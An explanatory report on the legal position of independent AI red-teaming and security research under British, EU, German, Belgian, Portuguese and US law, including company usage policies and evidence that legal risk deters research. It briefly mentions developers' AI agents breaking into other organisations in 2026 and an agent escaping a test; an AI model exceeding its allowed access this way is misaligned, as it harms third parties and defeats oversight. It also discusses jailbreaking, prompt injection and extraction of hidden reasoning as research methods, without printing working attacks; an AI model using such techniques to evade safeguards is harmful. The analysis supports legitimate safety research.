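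The Crown Prosecution Service can decline to bring a case that is not in the public interest. In evidence to MPs, published as TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness* (2026), the criminal law professor John Child agreed that prosecutors have no wish to pursue legitimate security experts. But he objected that a researcher who was prosecuted could not seek acquittal by arguing that the work was important. Researchers therefore depend on prosecutors' goodwill. In England and Wales, a company can also start a private prosecution, a power American developers lack, although the Crown Prosecution Service may take the case over and drop it.

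The Computer Misuse Act applies if either the person or the computer is in the United Kingdom. A researcher in Leeds who tests a model running in Virginia therefore has to consider both that Act and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

### How the Act defines lack of authority

Under section 17, a person's access is unauthorised if they are not entitled to control that kind of access to the program or data, and nobody who is entitled has consented "to access by him of the kind in question". Consent is therefore personal, and it can cover one kind of access without covering others.

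The definition of access is also wide. It includes using a program, which means causing it to run, and having data output from the computer. The American argument that a jailbroken answer was not on the server beforehand is therefore much weaker in Britain, where every prompt counts as access simply because it makes the developer's computer run a program.

Judges have disagreed about whether the Act covers people who are allowed to use a system but use it for an improper purpose. In 1997 the High Court held that two police officers had not broken the Act by having colleagues look up cars on the police computer for private purposes. Two years later the House of Lords, then the highest court, criticised that reasoning in a case about an American Express employee. She was allowed to open the customer accounts assigned to her, but opened others and passed the details to fraudsters. The Lords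 held that permission to see some accounts did not authorise her to see the rest. British courts have since convicted a number of police officers for searching databases out of curiosity or for personal ends. The US Supreme Court held in *Van Buren* that similar conduct was not a crime.

Implied consent also has limits. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent a former employer about five million emails. Anyone who runs an email server implicitly consents to receiving email, but the High Court held that this consent did not cover messages sent to disrupt the system. That was a section 3 case, and the disruption mattered. Still, AI developers are far more explicit about what they allow than that employer was. A prosecutor could argue that a company whose terms ban jailbreaking consents to ordinary prompts but not to jailbreaks, and that a researcher who read the terms knew this.

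The best reply is that "kind" of access refers to the Act's list of altering, copying, using and outputting. On that reading, a jailbreak and a recipe request are the same kind of access, since both use the model and produce text. A court would have good reason to prefer this reading, because otherwise any company could create crimes by editing its terms of use. But no British court appears to have ruled on a jailbreak, and the older cases do not clearly favour the researcher.

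### Six years of campaigning

In January 2020 campaigners began pressing for an amendment to protect security professionals. Their coalition, CyberUp, now includes the employers' group CBI and the technology trade body techUK. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that the home secretary announced a review in 2021 and that a 2023 consultation disappointed the campaigners. In January 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected an amendment, saying cyber criminals could exploit it as a loophole.

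The government's position changed on December 3, 2025, when the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced that it was looking at a statutory defence for researchers "to spot and share vulnerabilities", as quoted in CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*. A statutory defence is a rule written into the law that makes a person not guilty even though they did the forbidden act.

Ministers then began to describe a narrower defence. In a House of Lords debate on March 4, Lord Katz spoke of a "limited defence" to section 1 alone, for "trusted" researchers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Fuller had warned of a hacker's charter, and Katz answered that officials were working with system owners as well as security firms and had briefed more than 100 interested parties.

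Child thinks the fear of abuse is misplaced. Parliament could put the burden of proof on the defendant, and Child finds it almost ridiculous to suppose that real criminals could show they had acted in the public interest. That seems right for a ransomware gang, but it is less clear for someone who breaks in out of curiosity and calls it research once caught. A duty to report promptly, which Belgium and Portugal both impose, would address many of these cases, since the person would have to come forward before being caught.

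### A defence for about 300 people

In the King's Speech of May 13, 2026, which set out its plans for new laws, the government included reform of the Computer Misuse Act in a National Security Bill. In the accompanying notes, it promised to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals", according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*.

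Eight days later, people whom officials had briefed described the details to The Record, a news site. According to its article *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Scanning usually means sending automated probes to many machines to see what software they run and whether it has known flaws. Commercial services such as Shodan and Censys already do this continuously from outside Britain.

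Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. They could not confirm it was real or find out how serious it was, though companies routinely ask for proof before they fix anything. They would also have to do the testing themselves rather than direct others to do it.

Only British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify. Officials reportedly said about 300 people are accredited, or 0.4 percent of a workforce of nearly 70,000. Critics pointed out that this excludes most academics, hobbyists and bug bounty hunters, who find many of the flaws that companies fix. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, said such a rule would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

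The proposal did not account for AI agents, which many security firms now use to look for flaws. If an accredited researcher leaves an agent running overnight, it is unclear whether the researcher has conducted the test personally. A strict reading would exclude much of the industry's current testing.

### Does the defence cover AI red teaming?

The government has not yet published its National Security Bill. It was calling the bill "forthcoming" on December 3, 2026, according to Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*. Six days later, KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026) described it as not yet published. The bill is separate from the UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026), which became law on July 8. That Act concerns organisations involved in threats from foreign powers and contains no defence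 for researchers.

The government repeated its promise on December 9, when it launched a national cyber security plan. The Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of “national reckoning”* (2026) says the defence would exist "so cyber security companies can test organisations' defences without fear of prosecution". Testing defences sounds broader than scanning, so ministers may have widened the proposal since May. But Martin points out in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* that the plan does not specify who would qualify or what safeguards would apply.

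The version reported in May would not protect most AI red teaming. A chatbot on a public website is an internet-facing system, but jailbreaking it tests how the model answers, while a scan examines what software the server runs. Even if a court interpreted "scan" to include jailbreaking, the duty to stop would prevent a tester whose first jailbreak worked from sending a second prompt to learn whether it worked reliably or on more dangerous requests. Few machine-learning researchers are likely to hold the accreditation, and large red-teaming studies depend on scripts and other models to write the prompts.

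A broader security defence could still fail to cover AI research. In February the Conservatives proposed a review of a defence for "ethical vulnerability research". The definition in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) covered access "authorised or otherwise", but the purpose had to be finding vulnerabilities to cyber attacks, and researchers could share their findings only with the people responsible for the system's security. An academic who published a paper on a model's dangerous answers would have failed that last condition. When asked what ethical vulnerability research meant, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan declined to define it technically and spoke of finding weaknesses through simulated attacks. A jailbreak test might fit that description, but a study of a model's bias would not.

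A researcher in Britain has no statutory research defence to unauthorised access until Parliament passes the new bill, because the scheme for testing whether AI can produce illegal images does not cover hacking offences.

### The EU's security-measure test

Directive 2013/40/EU sets minimum standards for computer crime law in nearly all EU countries. Article 3 requires them to criminalise intentional access "without right" to an information system where the offender acts "by infringing a security measure", at least in cases that are not minor. Access is without right if the owner has not authorised it and national law does not permit it. The directive does not define "security measure".

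The directive's recitals explain its purpose but are not binding by themselves. Under recital 17, breaching a user policy or terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if the breach is the only reason the access counts as unauthorised. The US Supreme Court left much the same question open in its *Van Buren* footnote. Recital 17 also excludes people who did not know they lacked permission and testers whom a company has hired. It does not mention researchers working on their own initiative, though recital 12 encourages governments to provide legal ways to find and report security gaps.

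The directive sets minimum standards, so national laws can be stricter. France and Belgium have long punished unauthorised access even when the intruder bypasses no security measure. A researcher therefore cannot rely on the directive without checking the law of the country concerned.

### Belgium, Portugal and Germany

Belgium has protected independent security researchers since February 2023, and rewrote the rules in 2024. Researchers do not need the system owner's permission. They must act without intent to defraud or cause harm, and do no more than is necessary and proportionate to verify a flaw. They must notify both the owner and the national cyber security centre within 24 hours of finding it, and send a full report within 72 hours. They may not publish without the centre's agreement. They also may not test the systems of some sensitive public bodies, including the intelligence services,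 without a prior written agreement.

Portugal added a similar protection to its cybercrime law in December 2025. The researcher's sole aim must be to find vulnerabilities and improve security by disclosing them, and they cannot seek financial gain beyond their normal pay. They must report vulnerabilities immediately, keep any data confidential and delete it within ten days of the repair. The law prohibits certain methods, including phishing, installing malware and overwhelming a service with traffic.

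Both laws protect far more people than the British proposal, since neither requires accreditation or a particular nationality, and both allow researchers to confirm that a flaw exists. For AI testers, the main uncertainty is whether a jailbreak reveals a "vulnerability". EU cyber security law defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and its definition of a cyber threat includes events that could harm people other than the system's users. A jailbreak that produces working malware might therefore qualify. Bias fits this definition as poorly as it fits the US copyright exemption for security research, since it can cause harm without anyone exploiting it. The reporting rules also suit a single flaw better than a study of thousands of answers, and Belgium's would let a public authority decide whether a paper criticising a company's model could be published.

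Section 202a of Germany's criminal code, which the courts applied in the best-known recent case, has no comparable exception. It sets a prison term of up to three years for people who overcome special protection to reach data not intended for them. That case began in 2021, when a freelance programmer was investigating a fault for a customer of Modern Solution, a company whose software linked small retailers to large online shopping sites. The programmer found a database password in the software, used it and found that the database held details of about 700,000 shoppers. After the programmer reported the problem and a blogger publicised it, Modern Solution complained to the police, who searched the programmer's home.

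The local court in Jülich at first refused to try the case, because it thought a password so easy to find gave the data no special protection. A higher court in Aachen disagreed. In January 2024 the Jülich court fined the programmer €3,000, and later appeals by the programmer failed. The courts held in effect that a badly hidden password is still a security measure. This is a defensible reading of section 202a, since weak protection does not make data public, but it gave a criminal record to someone who had exposed a serious leak.

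The German justice ministry published a draft law in November 2024 under which access would not count as unauthorised if the person meant to find and report a security gap and the access was necessary for that. The governing coalition collapsed within days and the draft lapsed. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised to give security researchers legal certainty. CyberUp nevertheless lists Germany among the countries with clearer safeguards than Britain, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Campaign urges UK cyber law reform to back researchers* (2026). German law is narrower than section 1 of the British Act because it requires the person to overcome special protection, but that requirement did not help the programmer in the Modern Solution case.

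### The international conventions

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which the United States, Britain and most EU countries have joined, requires its members to criminalise intentional access "without right". It lets them limit the offence to people who breach security measures or act with dishonest intent. Britain chose neither limit. Child is therefore correct that the British offence is broader than the treaty requires, and Parliament could add a research defence without leaving the convention.

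The UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024, and it takes effect after 40 countries have ratified it. Its article on illegal access offers countries the same choices. Governments are to recognise the contribution of legitimate security researchers, but only as far as their own laws allow, so the convention does not oblige any country to create a defence.

### Cases B, C and F

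| Case | United States, CFAA | Britain | EU minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: jailbreak from a valid account | Probably legal | Unsettled, with a higher risk | Probably not covered |
| C: new account after a ban | Serious risk | Probably an offence | Depends on how the developer enforced the ban |
| F: leaked key or server break-in | Crime | Crime | Crime |

The jailbreak in Case B is riskier in Britain than in the United States. An American researcher can argue that the system was open to them, but a British researcher has to persuade a court either that the developer's consent to use the model covered a use the terms forbid, or that the researcher did not know the use was forbidden. Under the EU standard, recital 17 rules out the argument based on the terms, so the only remaining question is whether a model's refusal is a security measure. It probably isn't, because the measure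 has to protect access to the system, and the researcher already has permission to use the system. As in US law, a prompt that retrieved a protected record would be riskier.

In Case C, the researcher cannot use the best American argument in Britain, which is that the developer lets anybody register. Section 17 requires consent to access by that particular person, and a developer that bans someone withdraws that consent, whatever name they use next. The researcher could still be innocent if the notice was so vague that they honestly believed a second account was allowed. EU law may be more lenient than British or American law. Someone who fills in the registration form again has arguably broken a rule without infringing a security measure, but that is harder to argue if they used a different payment card to get round a block on their first.

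Case F is a crime everywhere, and after the Modern Solution case a researcher in Germany could not expect much help from arguing that the company had left its key in public. The countries differ more in how they treat a researcher who finds a key and acts carefully. Suppose the researcher tries the key once to see whether it works, looks at nothing else and reports it the same day. That is still an offence under section 1 in Britain, but it may well be lawful in Belgium, provided the researcher also reports it to the national centre. The Belgian defence would fail in Case F because the researcher misses the reporting deadline by keeping quiet and goes beyond what is necessary by running experiments.

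## What counts as good-faith research

Broadly, good-faith researchers test a system to find or fix its flaws, plan the work to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve safety. Most protections for outside testers depend on good faith, whether they come from a prosecutor, a company or a parliament. For example, someone who tries a leaked key once and reports it the same day has no more permission than someone who uses it for a month of experiments, so if the law treats the first person better, it is because they acted in good faith.

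Good faith is separate from authorisation, which depends on the owner's permission. Daniel Cuthbert, a consultant, tested a charity appeal's website because he feared it was a fraud. He meant well but had no authorisation. Nathan Van Buren was authorised to search the police database but did so for money. Good faith also doesn't guarantee competence, since an honest amateur can write a script that crashes a service. Competent people with no bad intentions can also do harm, as happened in 2026 when developers' agents broke into other organisations.

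### The Justice Department's definition

On May 19, 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Under *9-48.000*, the section of the department's manual for prosecutors that covers the Act, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research.

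The department took its definition from the Register of Copyrights' 2021 recommendation on the Section 1201 exemption for security research. It left out the exemption's requirement that researchers own the device or have the system owner's permission. That requirement would have made the policy almost useless, because most CFAA offences involve people who lack permission.

The first part of the definition requires the person to access the computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability. This is partly circular, since it uses "good-faith" to define good faith. "Correction" also caused some argument, according to README's *How far can 'good-faith' hacking go?* Taken literally, the word might cover someone who enters a stranger's server to repair it.

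The word "solely" in the policy is the bigger problem. In *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022), Andrew Crocker of EFF asks whether it excludes people who report a flaw but also get paid or give a talk about it at a hacking conference. If so, few professionals would qualify. A more sensible reading, which prosecutors don't have to adopt, applies "solely" to what someone does on the computer and not to why they do that kind of work. Under that reading, a consultant who only looks for flaws is there solely to test, even if they took the job for the money.

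The second part requires researchers to work in a manner "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". An unforeseen accident need not count against them, but a researcher who took no precautions cannot rely on good intentions. Orin Kerr, the computer crime scholar, told Krebs on Security that it was unclear what steps would be enough. Damage to a company's reputation should not count as harm here, since a company is neither an individual nor the public, but an outage that affects its customers should.

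Third, the findings must be used "primarily" to promote the security or safety of that class of device or service, or of its users. "Primarily" allows a secondary benefit, such as a fee or a published paper, which supports the more generous reading of "solely". Researchers do not have to tell the system's owner or wait before publishing. However, this part makes good faith depend on what happens after the access, when any offence is already complete. For example, someone might access a server with honest intentions and sell the flaw to criminals a week later.

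The policy gives extortion as its example of bad faith, and the Department of Justice's press release added that claiming to do research is "not a free pass". The example covers people who look for flaws to use as leverage, so it does not quite fit a researcher who thinks of demanding money only after finding a flaw. That researcher would still fail the third part of the definition.

### What the policy does not do

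The policy affects which cases federal prosecutors bring but doesn't change the offence. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA. If the section advises in writing against charges, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General, and in some cases get approval, before going ahead. These checks make a reckless prosecution less likely, but a defendant cannot enforce them in court. Kerr advised researchers to "be really careful" before relying on the policy.

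The Justice Department's CFAA charging policy has no effect on civil claims under the CFAA or on state hacking laws, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out. It also doesn't cover other federal crimes, such as stealing trade secrets or making illegal images.

The department can withdraw the policy at any time, and it replaced its 2014 policy with this one with immediate effect. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a test that is safe under today's policy could still lead to prosecution under a later one.

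The department does not appear to have changed the policy's substance so far. In May 2026 the manual still gave May 2022 as the date of the last update, and its definition of good faith matched the original word for word. Johnson quoted the policy from the department's website in October.

The Justice Department's newest AI guidance, issued on December 3, 2026, covers how companies manage their own systems. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, under the guidance, unplanned AI behaviour does not by itself create criminal liability, which may reassure a developer whose agent escapes from a test. The article mentions no new protection for people who test other companies' models.

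### Flaws that are not about security

Like the copyright exemption for security research, the department's definition covers only research on security flaws. A data leak is a security flaw, but bias, false answers and dangerous advice probably aren't, since a model can produce them without anyone attacking it. Jailbreaks are harder to classify because the user deliberately defeats a safeguard, as an attacker would, but may get only text that the developer didn't want the model to produce.

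A sympathetic prosecutor could read "vulnerability" broadly enough to include all of these. The definition mentions "safety" only in describing how researchers use their findings, so the word does not widen the kinds of flaw they may look for.

This gap matters less because other parts of the policy protect testers whether or not they acted in good faith. The department will not charge someone with exceeding authorised access unless code or configuration divides the computer into areas and the person entered one that was closed to them. Breaking the terms of a service that anyone can register for is not enough. For example, the department says it will not charge people for creating fictional accounts on hiring websites. The hiring audit in Case A therefore should not need a good-faith exception, and the jailbreak in Case B probably doesn't either.

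The gap matters much more once a developer has told a researcher to stop. If the researcher receives and understands an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter, the department will treat them as unauthorised from then on. A security researcher who continues can still claim good faith under the policy, but someone testing for bias may not be able to. Crocker objects that Facebook and LinkedIn have sent these letters to researchers and journalists whose access they disliked. By sending one, a company can make a critic rely on a definition of good-faith research that may not cover their work.

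### HackerOne asks for an extension

On April 16, 2024, the bug bounty company HackerOne asked the department to close the gap. Its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* proposed protecting good-faith tests for harms such as bias, toxic content and misinformation. It would not protect extortion or "exfiltrating large volumes of data". The second exclusion could be a problem for the researcher in Case E, who may need to extract a lot of training data to show how much the model has memorised.

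The closest the department came to replying was a speech that September by Nicole Argentieri, who headed its Criminal Division and was one of the people HackerOne had written to. In *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*, she praised AI red teaming, including tests for discrimination. She said the department would revise its 2017 advice to organisations on running vulnerability disclosure programmes to cover AI, and would ask researchers about their concerns over criminal law. HackerOne (2024) welcomed the speech. But advice on how a company can permit research does not help a researcher whom the company has refused, and Argentieri did not promise to change the charging policy.

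HackerOne tried again on October 27, 2025, by writing to the White House science office. In *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it complained that "no action has yet been taken" to protect wider AI research and asked the office to lead an effort across government. The office does not appear to have replied publicly. Johnson (2026) reports in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that HackerOne, having received no further guidance from the department, published a safe harbour in January 2026 for companies to adopt themselves.

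### A wider definition and a narrower one

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* starts from the department's definition and extends it to any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, is much narrower.

| | Department of Justice | Longpre and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws covered | Security flaws and vulnerabilities | Any unwanted behaviour of the AI system | Technical vulnerabilities, excluding red teaming of models |
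| Purpose | Solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw | Research in the public interest | Solely to find a flaw and report it to Anthropic |
| Publication | No fixed rule, but findings must mainly serve security or safety | After an agreed period, usually 90 days from the report | After written notice from Anthropic |
| Who decides | Federal prosecutors | A court if necessary, and never the company alone | Anthropic |

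The wider definition is weak because its subject matter excludes hardly anyone. Even a criminal who wants instructions for a bomb is trying to produce behaviour that the usage policy forbids. Whether someone qualifies then depends entirely on their conduct, including whether they report what they find and avoid harming others. That seems a reasonable trade-off, since it is easier to check whether someone sent a report than to establish what they were thinking when they typed a prompt.

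Anthropic's definition is easier for a company to apply, but it leaves out most of what AI researchers do. The company asks people to email it about jailbreaks, yet its policy excludes the testing that finds them. The terms it published in May 2026 for its infrastructure and code bug bounty also exclude this testing. Anthropic could therefore thank a researcher for reporting a jailbreak without having promised any protection for the testing that found it.

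Anthropic also requires researchers to obey all applicable laws. This is a problem if the access itself may be an offence, because Anthropic promises not to take legal action but does not expressly authorise the access. Longpre and colleagues ask companies to avoid this problem by declaring the research "authorized" under the CFAA.

### Five hard examples

Suppose a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it. Anthropic's rules for technical flaws would forbid this without written notice, and Longpre and colleagues would normally expect the researcher to report it and wait. Under the department's definition, whether this counts as good faith depends on whether publication mainly helps people defend themselves or mainly helps attackers. A researcher who warned the developer months earlier and left out the most dangerous details has a good case. Posting a prompt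 that reliably produces weapon instructions, with no warning to anyone, would be hard to defend. But requiring researchers to wait for a complete fix would be unreasonable, since developers may never block every version of a jailbreak, so a fixed waiting period suits AI better.

A competitor's motives are more suspect, but none of the three definitions excludes competitors automatically. Under the department's wording, findings can promote the security of the "class" of service the tested computer belongs to, so a competitor that uses them to secure its own chatbot might qualify without telling the developer whose system it tested. It would not qualify if it mainly wanted material for an advertisement or answers to train its own model on. The Google DeepMind staff who helped extract ChatGPT's training data have a stronger claim to good faith because they warned OpenAI before publishing.

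Wanting to embarrass the company should not by itself count against a journalist. An article about a chatbot that gives teenagers dangerous advice can protect the public by embarrassing the developer into acting. Longpre and colleagues propose that companies promise not to use a possible threat to their interests as a reason for restricting research. The journalist may still fall outside the department's policy, because dangerous advice may not be a security flaw. The *New York Times*'s prompting of ChatGPT would be harder to defend as good-faith research, even under a wider definition, because the newspaper was collecting evidence for its own copyright suit.

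The researcher paid by bounty should be the easiest case. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request. Its separate bounty for technical flaws requires that people test for the "sole purpose" of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic evidently thinks researchers can meet that requirement while hoping for a reward. It forbids them from demanding payment as a condition of disclosing the flaw, which is a sensible line between a bounty and extortion.

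A hobbyist with no institution can meet all three definitions, because none requires a degree, an employer or accreditation. The defence that British officials described in May 2026 would exclude almost all hobbyists. Accreditation may be some evidence of a person's competence, but it is weak evidence of their purpose. Hobbyists' main disadvantage is in proving good faith, since a university researcher can often point to an ethics review or a supervisor who approved the plan.

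### Who should decide, and when

A developer knows its own systems and can often tell quickly whether a test caused harm. But it has a stake in whether the research is judged to be in good faith, especially when the findings are embarrassing. Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance, a company should not make that judgment alone, or withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement. If the two sides cannot agree, they should look to accepted practice.

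Accepted practice is less settled in AI than in computer security. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers disagree widely about whether to warn companies before publishing, and whether to release the prompts at all. Leonard Bailey, who helped develop the Justice Department's charging policy, told SC Media that it is surprisingly hard to write a law that protects real researchers without creating a loophole. Bailey invited researchers to define the norms themselves. AI researchers would have to define some of those norms before a prosecutor or judge could rely on their customs.

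Prosecutors are more independent than developers, but they usually decide in private, and their decision not to charge someone does not bind a state or a company. A court is the best place to settle a serious dispute because it can hear both sides and give reasons, but by the time a case gets there, the researcher may have gone months without their computers and spent a lot on lawyers. Review by a university or another independent body before the test would spare some researchers this. It should be optional, because compulsory review would exclude hobbyists and could delay urgent work.

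Whoever decides whether research was in good faith should judge the researcher's purpose and precautions by what they knew when they ran the test. Later conduct, such as offering the flaw for sale the next day, can be evidence of that purpose. But a badly timed blog post should not turn an honest test into a hacking offence. If publishing the findings does harm, the law can deal with the publication separately. Researchers, with or without an institution, can help show good faith by writing a dated plan before they start, setting limits on what the test may touch, and keeping a full log.

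## How legal risk deters research, and how strong the evidence is

A dated plan and a full log help only researchers who go ahead with a test. Others may drop a lawful test because they fear a lawsuit or a closed account. Lawyers use the term "chilling effect" when people give up lawful and useful activity for fear of legal or other penalties. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) would have a chilling effect if it discouraged the hiring audit in Case A, which is very unlikely to be a crime. Discouraging someone from breaking into a developer's server, as in Case F, is not a chilling effect, because Congress intended the CFAA to do that.

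### From an unclear rule to a missing study

The usual explanation of how legal risk deters research has four steps. First, a law or contract leaves it unclear whether a test is allowed. Second, the researcher fears a penalty. Third, the researcher or a university lawyer decides that the test is not worth the risk. Fourth, nobody does the study, or nobody publishes it. Evidence for one step doesn't establish the next. For example, showing that a contract forbids jailbreaking doesn't show that it deters researchers, because they may not have read it.

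Legal risk can also change research without stopping it. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who wait for others to go first and then copy their methods, who test text instead of more provocative images, or who share findings only with close contacts. These researchers may still publish, but later or about a less important risk.

Prosecution is the most serious penalty for AI testing, and it also appears to be the rarest. A lawsuit can take up months of a researcher's time and lead to large legal fees even if the company loses. Losing an account is much more likely than either, and Longpre and colleagues think this risk alone may deter researchers who need the same account for other projects. Researchers may also worry about losing a company's goodwill. In 2024 there was a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's research programmes,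 which gave researchers a reason to stay on good terms with them. No single reform would remove all these fears. For instance, a prosecutor's promise not to charge researchers would not stop a company from closing their accounts.

### What the terms said in 2024

In early 2024 Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Most prohibited the jailbreaks and similar methods that outsiders had used to find flaws, but Cohere allowed adversarial attacks if testers immediately reported any harmful output. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have a way to appeal a penalty. Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI to ask whether its usage policy exempted research, but got no reply.

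This is good evidence that the rules were restrictive and often unclear, because anyone could check the documents. The evidence about how researchers reacted is weaker, because it comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who had all chosen to do safety research. As the paper acknowledges, this leaves out people who were put off entirely, so it may understate the problem. But the authors were also campaigning for a safe harbour, and may have noticed bad experiences more than uneventful ones.

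### What the terms say in late 2026

The rules have not become noticeably more permissive since. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid using its services for "unsolicited safety testing" or "circumventing our safeguards", but permit "model evaluation and benchmarking" within the policy's limits. The policy does not define these terms, so a researcher planning a bias audit cannot be sure whether it counts as permitted evaluation or forbidden testing. The ban on unsolicited testing might not apply to tests of OpenAI's own models, since it could mean using ChatGPT to probe someone else's system, but a cautious university lawyer would probably assume that it covers both. OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners, and users can appeal against penalties.

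Anthropic still requires prior authorisation for jailbreaking. Its current policy took effect on November 12, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or limit their access instead of closing the account. The policy also forbids using Claude to get round the guardrails of other platforms. Red-teaming studies often use one model to write attacks on another, so a researcher could breach Anthropic's terms while testing a competitor's model.

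Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bans getting round safety filters, including by "manipulating the model to contravene our policies". A related help page, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, lists prompt injection as a violation. Google warns there of consequences for repeated violations. It also says it will notify users of confirmed violations, so a researcher who gets a notice at least knows there is a problem.

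The terms for xAI's models now use the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) bans "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection". xAI's earlier *Acceptable Use Policy* let people circumvent safeguards if they were part of an official red team or had the company's "official blessing". Since August 2026, anyone outside the official red team has needed "official written consent". The new policy lists jailbreaking under the instruction to "comply with the law", which may lead researchers to think it is a crime, although jailbreaking from a valid account is probably legal under the CFAA. Elon Musk's social network X has added a similar ban to its 2026 terms, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*.

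Meta's position in 2024 was unusual because researchers could download its Llama 2 model. Longpre and colleagues found that Meta offered some protection for tests such as extracting training data, but that Meta alone decided whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Meta could also withdraw the licence. Researchers who had already downloaded the weights could then still run the tests, but might no longer have the right to.

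Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek as of November 2025. They concluded that these terms would prohibit independent work on breaching guardrails. They also struggled to tell which of Google's several policies applied to its Gemini models. They did not interview affected researchers, so their study, too, is better evidence of what the rules prohibit than of how they affect research.

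### Suspensions and threats

Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect researchers' anonymity, so others cannot judge how common the suspensions were or what prompted them.

The exception is Reid Southen, the artist whose account Midjourney repeatedly suspended. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were testing whether the image generator would reproduce copyrighted material. Southen lost time and money because of the suspensions, but *IEEE Spectrum* published the findings in January 2024. The case is good evidence that a company penalised research, but not that the penalty stopped it. Southen was also one of the safe-harbour paper's 23 authors, so its account of the suspensions is not independent confirmation.

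Midjourney's terms at the time warned that if users knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues see this as a way to deter research into copyright. The clause targets infringers, but a researcher who deliberately prompts for copied images could reasonably worry that Midjourney would treat them as an infringer.

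OpenAI gave researchers two other reasons for caution in 2024. In February it told a court that the *New York Times* had paid someone to "hack" its products. In September it emailed people who had tried to get its new o1 model to reveal its hidden reasoning, warning them that they could lose access. One of them, who managed Mozilla's bug bounty programmes for generative AI, complained that the warning got in the way of safety research. OpenAI does not appear to have sued any of these testers.

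OpenAI now explicitly forbids attempts to extract hidden reasoning, which it calls "protected reasoning", by circumventing safeguards, reverse engineering or unauthorised access. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues published research on extracting such reasoning a few months before this policy took effect. A team that repeated their work on OpenAI's models without permission would find it harder to argue that the rules were unclear.

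Threats against researchers continue in the wider field of computer security. As of July 2026, *Research Threats*, an archive run by the advocacy group disclose.io, listed 75 confirmed incidents. The latest was from May, when critics accused Microsoft of threatening a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse with a possible criminal investigation. The researcher had published unpatched Windows flaws along with code for exploiting them, and Microsoft argued that this broke its disclosure process. It is hard to infer from this case how Microsoft would treat someone who tested a chatbot and reported the results privately. It is also impossible to tell from the archive how often threats occur, because nobody knows how many researchers did similar work without being threatened, or were threatened and kept quiet.

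Access has also become harder for AI researchers because of factors unrelated to their work. Anthropic tightened its identity checks in response to distillation, and state AI laws that hold developers accountable for incidents may make companies quicker to block unusual activity.

### What researchers say they gave up

Nobody appears to have systematically surveyed AI researchers about whether legal risk deters them, so the best evidence on researchers' decisions comes from neighbouring fields. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain who had experience of legal risk, and eight professionals who support researchers in such situations. The researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. The interviews lasted 54 hours in total, according to *Above the Parapets*, a post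 on disclose.io's blog.

*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, a Lawfare article by Belen Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026), summarises the results of Park and Thomas's study. It describes researchers who abandoned projects, withheld findings or avoided whole areas of work. Participants mentioned contract law far more often than any other legal risk, followed by the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and then US digital copyright law. Many of their projects risked breaching the terms of the systems they studied, as AI testing often does.

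The interviews also show how universities can add to the deterrent effect. Participants' experiences with institutional lawyers were more often bad than good, and one warned that these lawyers "are there to protect the university", not the researcher. Some universities defended their staff against legal threats, but researchers who had worked in both academia and industry generally felt better protected in industry.

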